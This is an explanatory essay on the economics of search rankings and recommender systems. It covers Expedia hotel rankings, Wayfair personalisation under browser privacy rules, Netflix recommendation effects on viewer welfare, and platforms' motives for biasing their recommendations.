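Ursu's model has the same starting point as the logit, with hotel j giving a customer the utility

u(j) = v(j) + ε(j).

But here v(j) is what she can tell from the list, such as the price and number of stars, and ε(j) is what she learns by clicking. (In the Netflix model, the viewer knows both parts before she chooses.) Clicking on a hotel in position r has a cost, measured in units of utility, of

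c(r) = exp(k + δr),

where k sets the general level of search costs and δ determines how quickly they rise further down the list.

Suppose a customer has already found a hotel that is worth $12 more to her than its price. She thinks another hotel has a 50% chance of being worth $20 more than its price and a 50% chance of being worth less than its price. Clicking on it gives her a 50% chance of gaining $8, or $4 on average. She will click if the search cost is $2, but not if it is $5.

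The model describes this choice with a reservation utility, z(j), which is how good her best option so far would have to be for her to stop caring whether she clicks on hotel j. It solves

c = E[max(u(j) − z(j), 0)].

In the example, z is $16 when the search cost is $2, and $10 when the search cost is $5. A customer behaving optimally clicks on hotels in order of their reservation utility, from highest to lowest. She stops when the utility of the best hotel she has inspected exceeds the reservation utility of every hotel left, and then books that hotel or nothing.

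The model can separate position from taste because position affects z(j) but not u(j), whereas taste affects both. Once the customer has clicked, she has already paid the $2 or $5, so that amount doesn't affect whether she books. If a high position instead made the hotel seem better, it should also raise bookings among people who had clicked.

Customers may also click on the top hotels because they assume that the site puts its best hotels first. To test this, Ursu used advertisements for unnamed discounted hotels, which Expedia often placed in position 5. The advertisement pushed the fifth hotel down to position 6 without changing its rank among the hotels. The hotel's chance of a click fell by about 1.8 percentage points, or 2.1 after adjusting for differences between hotels and searches.

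Ursu concludes that position works through search costs rather than expectations. The test is clever but not very precise, since the 95% interval for the 1.8-point estimate includes zero. The advertisement may also have done more than move the hotel down one place, because clicks near the top of the list normally fell by only about 0.6 points per position. It could have drawn clicks itself, but the data don't record clicks on advertisements. In a 2025 presentation of another hotel search model, Kaye finds that search costs and customers' beliefs both contribute to the effect of position.

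### How much a better order is worth

Because hotels have prices, Ursu can express the search cost in dollars. In four popular destinations, moving a hotel down one place raised the cost of clicking on it by $0.84 to $5.09, and by $2.64 on average. The published 2018 version of *The Power of Rankings* puts the average at $1.92. Earlier estimates from data without random rankings were as high as $35.

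Ursu also simulated a list that puts the hotels with the highest expected utility first. Compared with Expedia's ranking, it made customers who booked $28.69 better off on average. Averaging the results for the four destinations gives this breakdown:

| Source of the gain | Average value |
|---|---|
| Lower search costs | $12.59 |
| Hotels that suited customers better | $10.99 |
| Lower prices | $5.11 |

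Bookings rose in all four destinations, by 2.6% to 7%. Expedia's revenue rose in three of them and fell by 5.1% in the fourth, where customers switched to hotels that were $9.47 cheaper on average.

The dollar amounts are much less certain than the effect of position on clicks. The four destinations had only 161 bookings in total. The model's estimate of the basic cost of a click is more than $127, which Ursu considers hard to interpret because most people in the data clicked only once. The model also implies that customers prefer hotels with worse reviews, so it probably omits some aspect of quality.

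Prices were not random either, unlike in the film-rental experiment described earlier. Ursu shows that the hotel and the date of the trip explain most of the variation in prices, so hotels were probably not charging individual customers according to their tastes. But if expensive hotels have appealing features that the data don't record, customers will look less sensitive to price than they are, and every dollar estimate will be too high.

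Greminger (2022) studied how much the best ranking for customers differs from the best ranking for revenue. In the later *Management Science* version, Greminger found that cheap products and those with high utility gain the most demand from a better position. Moving cheap products up could therefore reduce revenue even as sales rise. In the simulations, though, rankings designed for revenue, sales or customers' welfare each improved all three compared with the existing ranking, and the differences between the new rankings' results were small.

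### Personalised rankings and the retailer's margin

Expedia randomised the order of the hotels in its experiment. Other retailers have randomised whether customers get a personalised order, as Spotify did with podcasts.

Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, used an experiment in which a large online retailer showed some customers personalised rankings and others its bestsellers. Customers with personalised rankings searched more and bought more. More searching can mean that customers had trouble finding things, but in a search model people also keep clicking when the next product looks more promising, so clicks alone are a poor measure of whether customers are better off.

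The paper then estimates a model of how customers search together with a model of how the retailer orders products, which makes it possible to infer what the retailer was trying to achieve. In the chair example, a retailer that cared only about sales would put A first. If it put B first, or regularly favoured the more profitable of two products that a customer liked equally, it would be giving some weight to profit.

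Donnelly and colleagues find that the retailer's algorithm put positive weight on profitability, but that personalised rankings still increased consumer surplus substantially compared with the bestseller list. A ranking can be slightly worse for customers than the best possible one and still be much better than the alternative. They suggest that retailers may limit how much they favour profitable products because they want customers to return.

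*Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports a longer experiment at Wayfair, an American retailer of furniture and home goods. Between January 2020 and December 2021, Wayfair randomly switched off personalisation for some of 9 million customers. Those customers saw bestseller rankings, while the others saw rankings based on what they had browsed.

Customers with personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. Returns reflect what people thought of a product after it arrived. Only buyers can return something, and buyers with personalised rankings might differ from those without. But if personalisation had only led hesitant people to buy, returns would probably have risen.

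Niche products and products from small sellers were 15% more likely to appear near the top of a personalised page. Netflix's updates also moved viewing away from the biggest hits, but mostly towards moderately popular titles.

### What the Wayfair model adds

In Ursu's model, customers see the whole list without effort, and only clicking takes effort. Wayfair's data record which products appeared on the customer's screen, so Korganbekova and Zuber can treat viewing, clicking and buying as separate steps. A customer who has scrolled through 20 of 50 chairs hasn't seen the other 30, and has to guess whether they are worth scrolling to.

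Their model also lets customers apply what they learn about one product to others, and remember it on later visits. A customer who clicks on a cheap velvet chair and reads that it wobbles will expect less of similar chairs, but her opinion of oak tables will hardly change. The model uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method in which products with similar features tend to have similar utilities.

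Korganbekova and Zuber used the model to study privacy rules in web browsers. Apple's Safari may delete a site's record of a customer after seven days without a visit. To simulate this, they kept only the last seven days of browsing data, retrained Wayfair's algorithm and predicted how customers would respond to the new rankings. The algorithm's accuracy fell by nearly half, and customers' welfare fell from $25 to $18. Small sellers lost 8.6% of their revenue.

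The $7 is the loss from making personalisation worse, not from removing it, and it is sensitive to the details of the model. One passage in Korganbekova and Zuber's June 2024 draft gives the same fall from $25 to $18, but another gives a fall from $25 to $20. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (Ponte and Ferecatu, 2026) cites the Wayfair study for a different measure, a loss of 13.1% of the gain from personalisation.

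The method itself would work well for streaming. Korganbekova and Zuber could retrain the real algorithm and see what it recommended, whereas Zielnicki and colleagues had to use a substitute for Netflix's. Korganbekova and Zuber also checked their model against a brief change in 2020 to the Chrome browser's privacy settings, which affected only users of one version.

### How recommendations help people search

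The experiments above changed the order of a list, whereas Wan, Kumar and Li, in *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products?*, tested the recommendations that shops show beside a product. They worked with a medium-sized American retailer that had more than 35,000 products on its website, many of them clothes. The site showed four recommended products on each product's page to some randomly chosen visitors and hid them from the rest.

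The retailer used collaborative filtering, which recommends products that past visitors often looked at or bought together. If many people who viewed a striped top also viewed a linen shirt, the pair gets a high affinity score and the shirt appears on the striped top's page. According to Wan and colleagues, the retailer did not adjust these recommendations to favour profitable products or clear old stock.

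Visitors who saw recommendations were more likely to buy something. The products they viewed and bought were cheaper on average and had higher affinity scores with the first product they had viewed. Wan and colleagues use this score as a measure of how much value a product offers the visitor. They conclude that recommendations mainly help people find better products, rather than just making the site easier to navigate.

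The evidence from affinity scores is a little circular. The algorithm recommended products because they had high scores, so people who clicked on recommendations would see higher-scoring products even if they didn't like those products any better. Past recommendations may also have raised the scores by leading people from one product to another. The lower prices and additional purchases are more convincing evidence, because neither is part of the score.

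The experiment also showed that about three-quarters of the views of recommended products replaced other browsing. Each additional recommended product that a visitor viewed reduced views of search pages by 0.12 and views of category pages by 0.65.

Wan and colleagues got these numbers by comparing the two groups' use of other pages and scaling the difference by how many more recommended products the first group viewed. This works if recommendations affect people only through the pages they click on. But a visitor might see four small pictures, decide the shop has nothing for her and leave without clicking. The estimate would then include her departure as an effect of other people's clicks.

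### When the shop knows every probability

Some retailers go further and choose individual recommendations at random. ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site, has released data from a test in which it recommended items uniformly at random. If a slot can show any of 80 items, each has a 1/80 chance of appearing, whoever the customer is. An analyst can then estimate the average effect of a recommendation without knowing anything about the customers.

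Random recommendations in online shops, like random titles on Netflix, are less useful for estimating the effect of recommending an item to the people a good recommender would choose it for, because few of them match its choices. Out of a million random recommendations, about 12,500 would match if there were 80 items, but only about 143 would match with Netflix's 7,000 titles.

A shop can also mix random choices with its usual ones. Ponte and Ferecatu study a rule that picks an item at random with probability ε and otherwise shows the best performer for the customer's segment. With ε at 10% and 80 items, the best performer has a 90.125% chance of appearing and each of the others has a 0.125% chance. The analyst knows both probabilities and can use inverse-probability weighting, but a click on one of the other items then counts 800 times.

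Ponte and Ferecatu are interested in this rule because it protects privacy. If a bookshop always recommends fantasy novels to fantasy readers, a company tracking its pages can work out who the fantasy readers are. Random recommendations weaken the link between what people like and what the shop shows them, which makes that inference harder and also helps the analyst.

### A search cost or a bonus?

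In both the Expedia and Netflix models, a prominent product can attract more customers even if those customers did not like it more to begin with, but the models differ in what prominence does.

| | Expedia search model | Netflix demand model |
|---|---|---|
| What prominence changes | The cost of finding out about a hotel | The utility of playing a title |
| What the data record | Clicks and bookings | Plays |
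| Effect after a click | None | The model has no separate click |
| Unit of measurement | Dollars, using hotel prices | Utility only |

The distinction matters most for bad recommendations. Suppose a service puts a dull film in its best slot. In the search model, more people look at the film, find it dull and move on. In the Netflix model, the film gets a bonus and more people choose to play it. Both models could fit the same record of plays, because an abandoned film still counts as a play. Some of the recommendation bonus measured on Netflix may therefore come from viewers starting a film to find out whether they like it, which would count as search in a shop.

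Netflix could run a version of the Expedia test by treating the start of a film as the click and finishing it as the purchase. Suppose that moving films into a better slot at random raises the share of viewers who start them from 1% to 2%. If 60% of those who start a film finish it in either slot, the better slot has mostly led more people to try the films. If the share who finish falls to 40% in the better slot, many of the extra viewers probably didn't like what they found. As at Expedia, the people who start a film in a worse slot may be unusually keen, so the comparison would need to adjust for past viewing.

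The dollar values from the shops don't apply to streaming. A bad click on Expedia wastes a little time before the customer spends any money, while a bad choice on Netflix may waste half an hour but costs nothing extra. People also rarely book hotels but watch something most weeks, so they have many more chances to learn how good a streaming service's recommendations are.

Prices can also change what personalisation does for customers. In Kaye's model, personalised hotel rankings increase consumer surplus by 2.3% of booking revenue if prices stay the same. But hotels have a reason to charge more when their guests are a better match, and personalisation leaves consumers worse off once prices adjust. A studio can't raise the price of a single film on Netflix in this way, but Netflix could raise its monthly fee if recommendations make the whole service more valuable.

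## Are viewers better off for the extra viewing?

Even a perfect estimate of the recommendation bonus wouldn't show whether recommendations make a streaming service more valuable to its subscribers. A bonus of 1.1 triples the odds that a viewer plays a film, whether she loves it or would have been happier without it.

Economists distinguish decision utility, which determines what a person chooses, from experienced utility, which is how much she benefits from the choice. Viewing records reveal only decision utility.

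### The same plays, different benefits

Suppose a viewer can play one title, with intrinsic utility v = −2, or watch nothing, with utility 0. A recommendation bonus of β = 1.1 raises her chance of playing the title from 11.9% to 28.9%.

In the logit model, the expected utility of her best option is log(1 + exp v), leaving out a constant. The bonus might be real value, for example because the recommendation saves her a tedious search. Her expected utility then changes by

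log[1 + exp(v + β)] − log[1 + exp v] = 0.341 − 0.127 = +0.21.

Or the bonus might only sway her choice. She then acts as if the title were worth 1.1 more, but doesn't enjoy it any more than before. The calculation has to subtract the bonus whenever she plays the title. If P is her chance of playing it with the recommendation, the change is

log[1 + exp(v + β)] − βP − log[1 + exp v] = 0.341 − 0.318 − 0.127 = −0.10.

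The loss comes entirely from the 17% of days on which the recommendation changes her mind. On those days she would have been right to turn the title down, and playing it leaves her 0.61 worse off on average.

Two other explanations fit the same play rates. In both, the title is worth −0.9 to her, but without the recommendation she either thinks of it only 41% of the time or wrongly expects it to be worth −2.

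| What the recommendation does | Expected utility without it | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves her effort worth 1.1 | 0.127 | 0.341 | +0.21 |
| Makes her notice the title | 0.141 | 0.341 | +0.20 |
| Corrects an expectation that was too low | 0.258 | 0.341 | +0.08 |
| Only sways her choice | 0.127 | 0.023 | −0.10 |

Correcting a viewer's expectation of a title brings a smaller gain because on some days she would have played it anyway and enjoyed it just as much. So the MovieLens evidence that recommendations inform people makes it more likely that viewers benefit, but it doesn't show that they benefit much.

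The bonus could also be part saved effort and part influence that only sways the viewer's choice. She then gains as long as saved effort makes up more than about a third of the bonus. For titles she is very unlikely to play, which include most titles on Netflix, the threshold is closer to 40%.

Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about what recommendations are worth to users, because the recommendation bonus in their model could reflect several mechanisms with different effects on welfare.

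Intrinsic preference has a similar problem. The example assumes that v measures what the viewer would enjoy, but she may also play titles out of habit or to put off going to bed. Separating v from β therefore doesn't separate what is good for her from what only influences her choices.

### Did better recommendations lead to better choices?

The Netflix holdback test offers some evidence beyond the number of plays. Aridor and colleagues counted a title as completed if a user watched at least 15, 30 or 45 minutes of it on the first day, or all of it if it was shorter. Users whose recommender received the updates completed 1.3% more titles at each threshold and gave 0.57% more positive "thumbs" ratings.

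Although viewers watched more, the average title they played was no better. The share of titles watched for at least 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the share of positive ratings. The shares watched for 15 and 45 minutes didn't measurably change, and neither did the ratio of positive to negative ratings.

Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which the bonus affects decision utility but not what they call true utility. Suppose the bonus is 1.1 and the updates replace a recommended hit with a less famous title that suits the viewer better.

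| Viewer | Hit's true utility | Other title's true utility | Choice before | Choice after | Change in true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.5 | 1.0 | Hit | Other title | +0.5 |
| Beth | −1.5 | −0.4 | Nothing | Other title | −0.4 |

Anna switches to something she likes more. Beth used to watch nothing and now plays something she would narrowly have passed up without the bonus. In this model, a viewer who switches like Anna always gains between 0 and the size of the bonus, while a viewer who starts watching like Beth always loses an amount in the same range. Switches raise the average quality of what people watch, and new plays lower it.

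Beth's loss follows from leaving the bonus out of true utility. Aridor and colleagues also say the bonus stands for easier searching, in which case Beth may be glad she didn't have to look for the title.

Average quality can also fall while viewers as a group gain. Suppose there are two switches like Anna's for every new play like Beth's, and that the average play was previously worth 0.8. Total utility rises by 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6 for each new play. It would have had to rise by 0.8 to keep the average the same, so the average falls. Viewers could therefore be better off despite the slightly lower shares at Netflix.

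Titles that users play later tend to be lower in quality, so people who play more titles usually have a lower average. To look at switches alone, Aridor and colleagues therefore compared the first title each user played, then the second, and so on. The comparison still isn't quite fair, because the updates caused some extra users to reach later positions, such as a tenth title.

To deal with this, the team calculated Lee bounds, which cover the best and worst cases for those extra users. Suppose there are two equally large groups. In the group with the old recommender, 1,000 users reach a tenth title and 600 like it. In the group with the updates, 1,010 reach it and 604 like it. If all ten extra users liked it, 594 of the other 1,000 did. If none of the ten liked it, 604 of the others did. So among users who would have reached a tenth title anyway, the effect on the share who like it is between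 −0.6 and +0.4 percentage points. The real bounds also include both gains and losses, so the test can't show whether the switches were improvements.

Ratings and completion are also rough measures of enjoyment. Netflix asks for a rating only after a user has watched for a while, so users who give up quickly don't leave one. And a viewer can finish a film and still regret watching it.

### Is engagement a good substitute for welfare?

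Subscribers decide each month whether Netflix is worth the fee. If better recommendations lead them to watch more and keep paying, they probably value the service more. This is the main argument for using engagement as a proxy for welfare. It assumes that watching more makes subscribers more likely to stay, and that staying reflects how much they benefit.

A simple correlation between viewing and retention is weak evidence that more viewing improves retention. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, point out that highly engaged users are likely to stay longer whether or not raising engagement improves retention. For example, someone with a lot of free time in the evenings will watch more and cancel less, but recommending another series to her won't increase her free time.

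Comparing results across many experiments is better, although chance can still mislead. If one group in an A/B test happens to include more keen viewers, its engagement and retention will both be higher even if the tested change did nothing. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) finds that this kind of error exaggerates the link between a short-term and a long-term measure at Netflix.

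The best evidence in favour of engagement comes from companies that have run long experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that a change that improves a measure in the short run rarely harms it in the long run.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found much the same at Netflix, where conclusions based on 14 days of data agreed with those from day 63 about 95% of the time. But the paper compared early and late values of the same measure, so the agreement shows that effects tend to last, not that more viewing leads to more retention.

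Some kinds of engagement are also more informative than others. According to *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026), clicks in one Netflix programme respond more to product changes than plays do, but are less closely tied to long-term engagement. Chou and colleagues tested ways of choosing winners on 123 past Netflix experiments and found that a new rule, which Netflix adopted, increased the estimated gains in the company's main long-term measure by 33%.

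The exceptions Sigerson and colleagues describe mostly involve the quality of content:

- Facebook removed some quality signals from the ranking for a random group of users, and turning off the ones against clickbait and advertising farms had the biggest effect. After a month the group was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active.
- YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.
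- Facebook cut its notifications to the relevant ones. People spent less time on the site at first, but more after a year.

A 60-day test could miss a reversal as slow as the first one. In the Netflix holdback test, the effects on engagement were stable or growing from week to week, which is somewhat reassuring. Nothing suggests that the updates promoted the equivalent of clickbait.

Even years of extra use may not mean that people are better off. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, a 2009 study of online DVD rentals cited in *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), found that people tended to leave worthy films lying around longer than more entertaining ones. They ordered films they wished they wanted to watch, but then watched what they felt like that evening. Streaming services mostly have data on these evening choices.

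*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) examines what happens when a platform optimises engagement for people with inconsistent preferences. A viewer who planned to watch one episode and watched four may have enjoyed the evening or may regret the last three, but the platform records four episodes either way. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a formal model by Anwar and Hardt in which a recommender steers users towards engaging but unsatisfying options.

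Netflix has less reason than an advertising-funded platform to encourage viewing that a subscriber will regret, since an extra hour brings it little money. Its recommender optimises plays and ratings as proxies for retention, but retention is an imprecise measure of welfare. If the monthly fee is $15 and better recommendations raise the value of the service to a subscriber from $20 to $30 a month, she keeps paying in both cases, so retention does not capture the gain. Retention also includes people who have forgotten to cancel.

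Engagement is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a routine update helps viewers, but a poor guide to how much. Netflix could learn more by surveying a random sample of subscribers in both groups of a holdback test, asking them a day later whether they were glad they had watched what they did. Including people who watched nothing would avoid the problem that extra viewers create for the ratings.

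### What can a flat-fee platform gain from biased recommendations?

So far we have assumed that the recommender is designed to find titles viewers want. A platform may have other aims, even if it charges nothing for individual titles.

A seller that sets a price for each product has a motive for bad recommendations that a flat-fee streaming service lacks. Peitz and Sobolev's *Inflated Recommendations* models a seller that may recommend a product to some people it doesn't suit. Suppose the product is worth $11 to picky customers it suits, $3 to picky customers it doesn't suit, and $9 to everyone else. If the two picky groups are equally large, and the seller recommends the product to all of the first group and a third of the second, a picky customer who gets the recommendation expects the product to be worth $9. The seller can then charge everyone $9.

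A platform's costs can still differ between titles. *Streaming Platform and Strategic Recommendation Bias* (Bourreau and Gaudin, 2018) models a platform that charges subscribers a flat fee but pays a royalty for each play. The platform steers subscribers towards cheaper content, but has to lower its fee to keep them.

In a simplified example with one subscriber, replacing all the expensive content with cheap content would save the platform $4 a month. Moving a share b of her viewing away from her ideal mix saves 4b dollars but makes the service worth 10b² dollars less to her. The platform does best with b = 0.2, which saves $0.80 and requires a fee cut of $0.40.

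If the platform charges all subscribers the same fee, some may even gain, because it has to set the fee low enough to keep those whose viewing it distorts most, and the others pay the same low fee. In Bourreau (2017), *Streaming platforms and recommendation bias*, raising the more expensive royalty lowers the subscription fee and leaves consumers' total surplus the same or higher. This requires subscribers to know how good the recommendations will be before they pay.

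Music services have made deals of this kind. Bourreau and Gaudin describe a 2014 agreement in which a group of independent labels accepted lower royalties from the online radio company Pandora in return for more plays. Pandora's experiments with steering barely changed how long people listened, so a platform that tracked only total engagement would barely have noticed the bias. *Dance to My Tune! Discovery Mode and Built-in Recommendation Bias* (Gambato and Sandrini, 2025) describes a similar arrangement at Spotify, whose "Discovery Mode" gives content providers extra recommendations in exchange for discounted royalties.

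**The platform's own titles.** Netflix licenses titles for fixed fees, so an extra play costs it nothing in royalties. Drugov and Jeon (2026), in *Dynamic Recommendation Bias*, show that it might still favour some titles because of future negotiations. In their model, a platform's profit in the next period is

profit = α × U(both) + (1 − α) × U(own),

where U(both) is what subscribers would pay for the platform's own and licensed titles together, U(own) is what they would pay for its own titles alone, and α is its bargaining power.

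Suppose α is 0.5, the full catalogue is worth $15 a month and the platform's own titles alone are worth $9. The platform earns $12 a month and the outside studio gets the other $3. If the platform recommends its own titles more often, more subscribers will conclude that those titles suit them. If this raises the value of its own titles to $11, the platform's profit rises to $13, because it would now earn more without the studio.

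The platform also wants subscribers to have high expectations of the full catalogue, so it has a reason to recommend whichever content is better overall. If the licensed titles are better and the platform has a lot of bargaining power, this second motive can outweigh the first, and the bias then favours the outside studio.

The predictions are more useful for their direction than their size. For example, the model predicts that the platform will recommend its own titles to everybody if both kinds of content are equally good and α is at most two-thirds, but in practice subscribers would notice.

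Misled viewers get less out of the service in this model, but the firms bear the cost because subscribers expect the bias and pay a lower fee. The platform would earn more if it could promise not to bias its recommendations, but subscribers can't check whether it keeps that promise. If the fee didn't adjust, subscribers would bear the loss.

*Dissecting Netflix's Self-Preferencing* (Leung, Qi and Strumpf, 2026) looks for such favouritism in the Netflix Top 10. Netflix originals were more likely to appear there than other titles with similar outside popularity, measured partly by visits to Wikipedia pages. Appearing in the Top 10 increased viewing, though less on devices that had already played a lot of Netflix. An earlier version (Leung et al., 2025) found that subscribers were more likely to cancel after a licensed series left the service, which suggests a motive for favouring originals.

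This is weaker evidence about the personalised recommender. People may read about a licensed series on Wikipedia but watch it on another service, so it would do less well on Netflix than its popularity suggests. Originals could also reach the Top 10 because Netflix advertises them more. The German economics institute ZEW's statement *Streaming Platforms* says researchers can't confirm a bias towards cheap content because the algorithms and personalised recommendations aren't public.

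Netflix itself could check for favouritism towards its originals by comparing the slots it gives to originals and to licensed titles that a viewer is equally likely to enjoy. Its demand model can predict those tastes, but if past promotion has inflated the apparent appeal of originals, the test would understate the bias.
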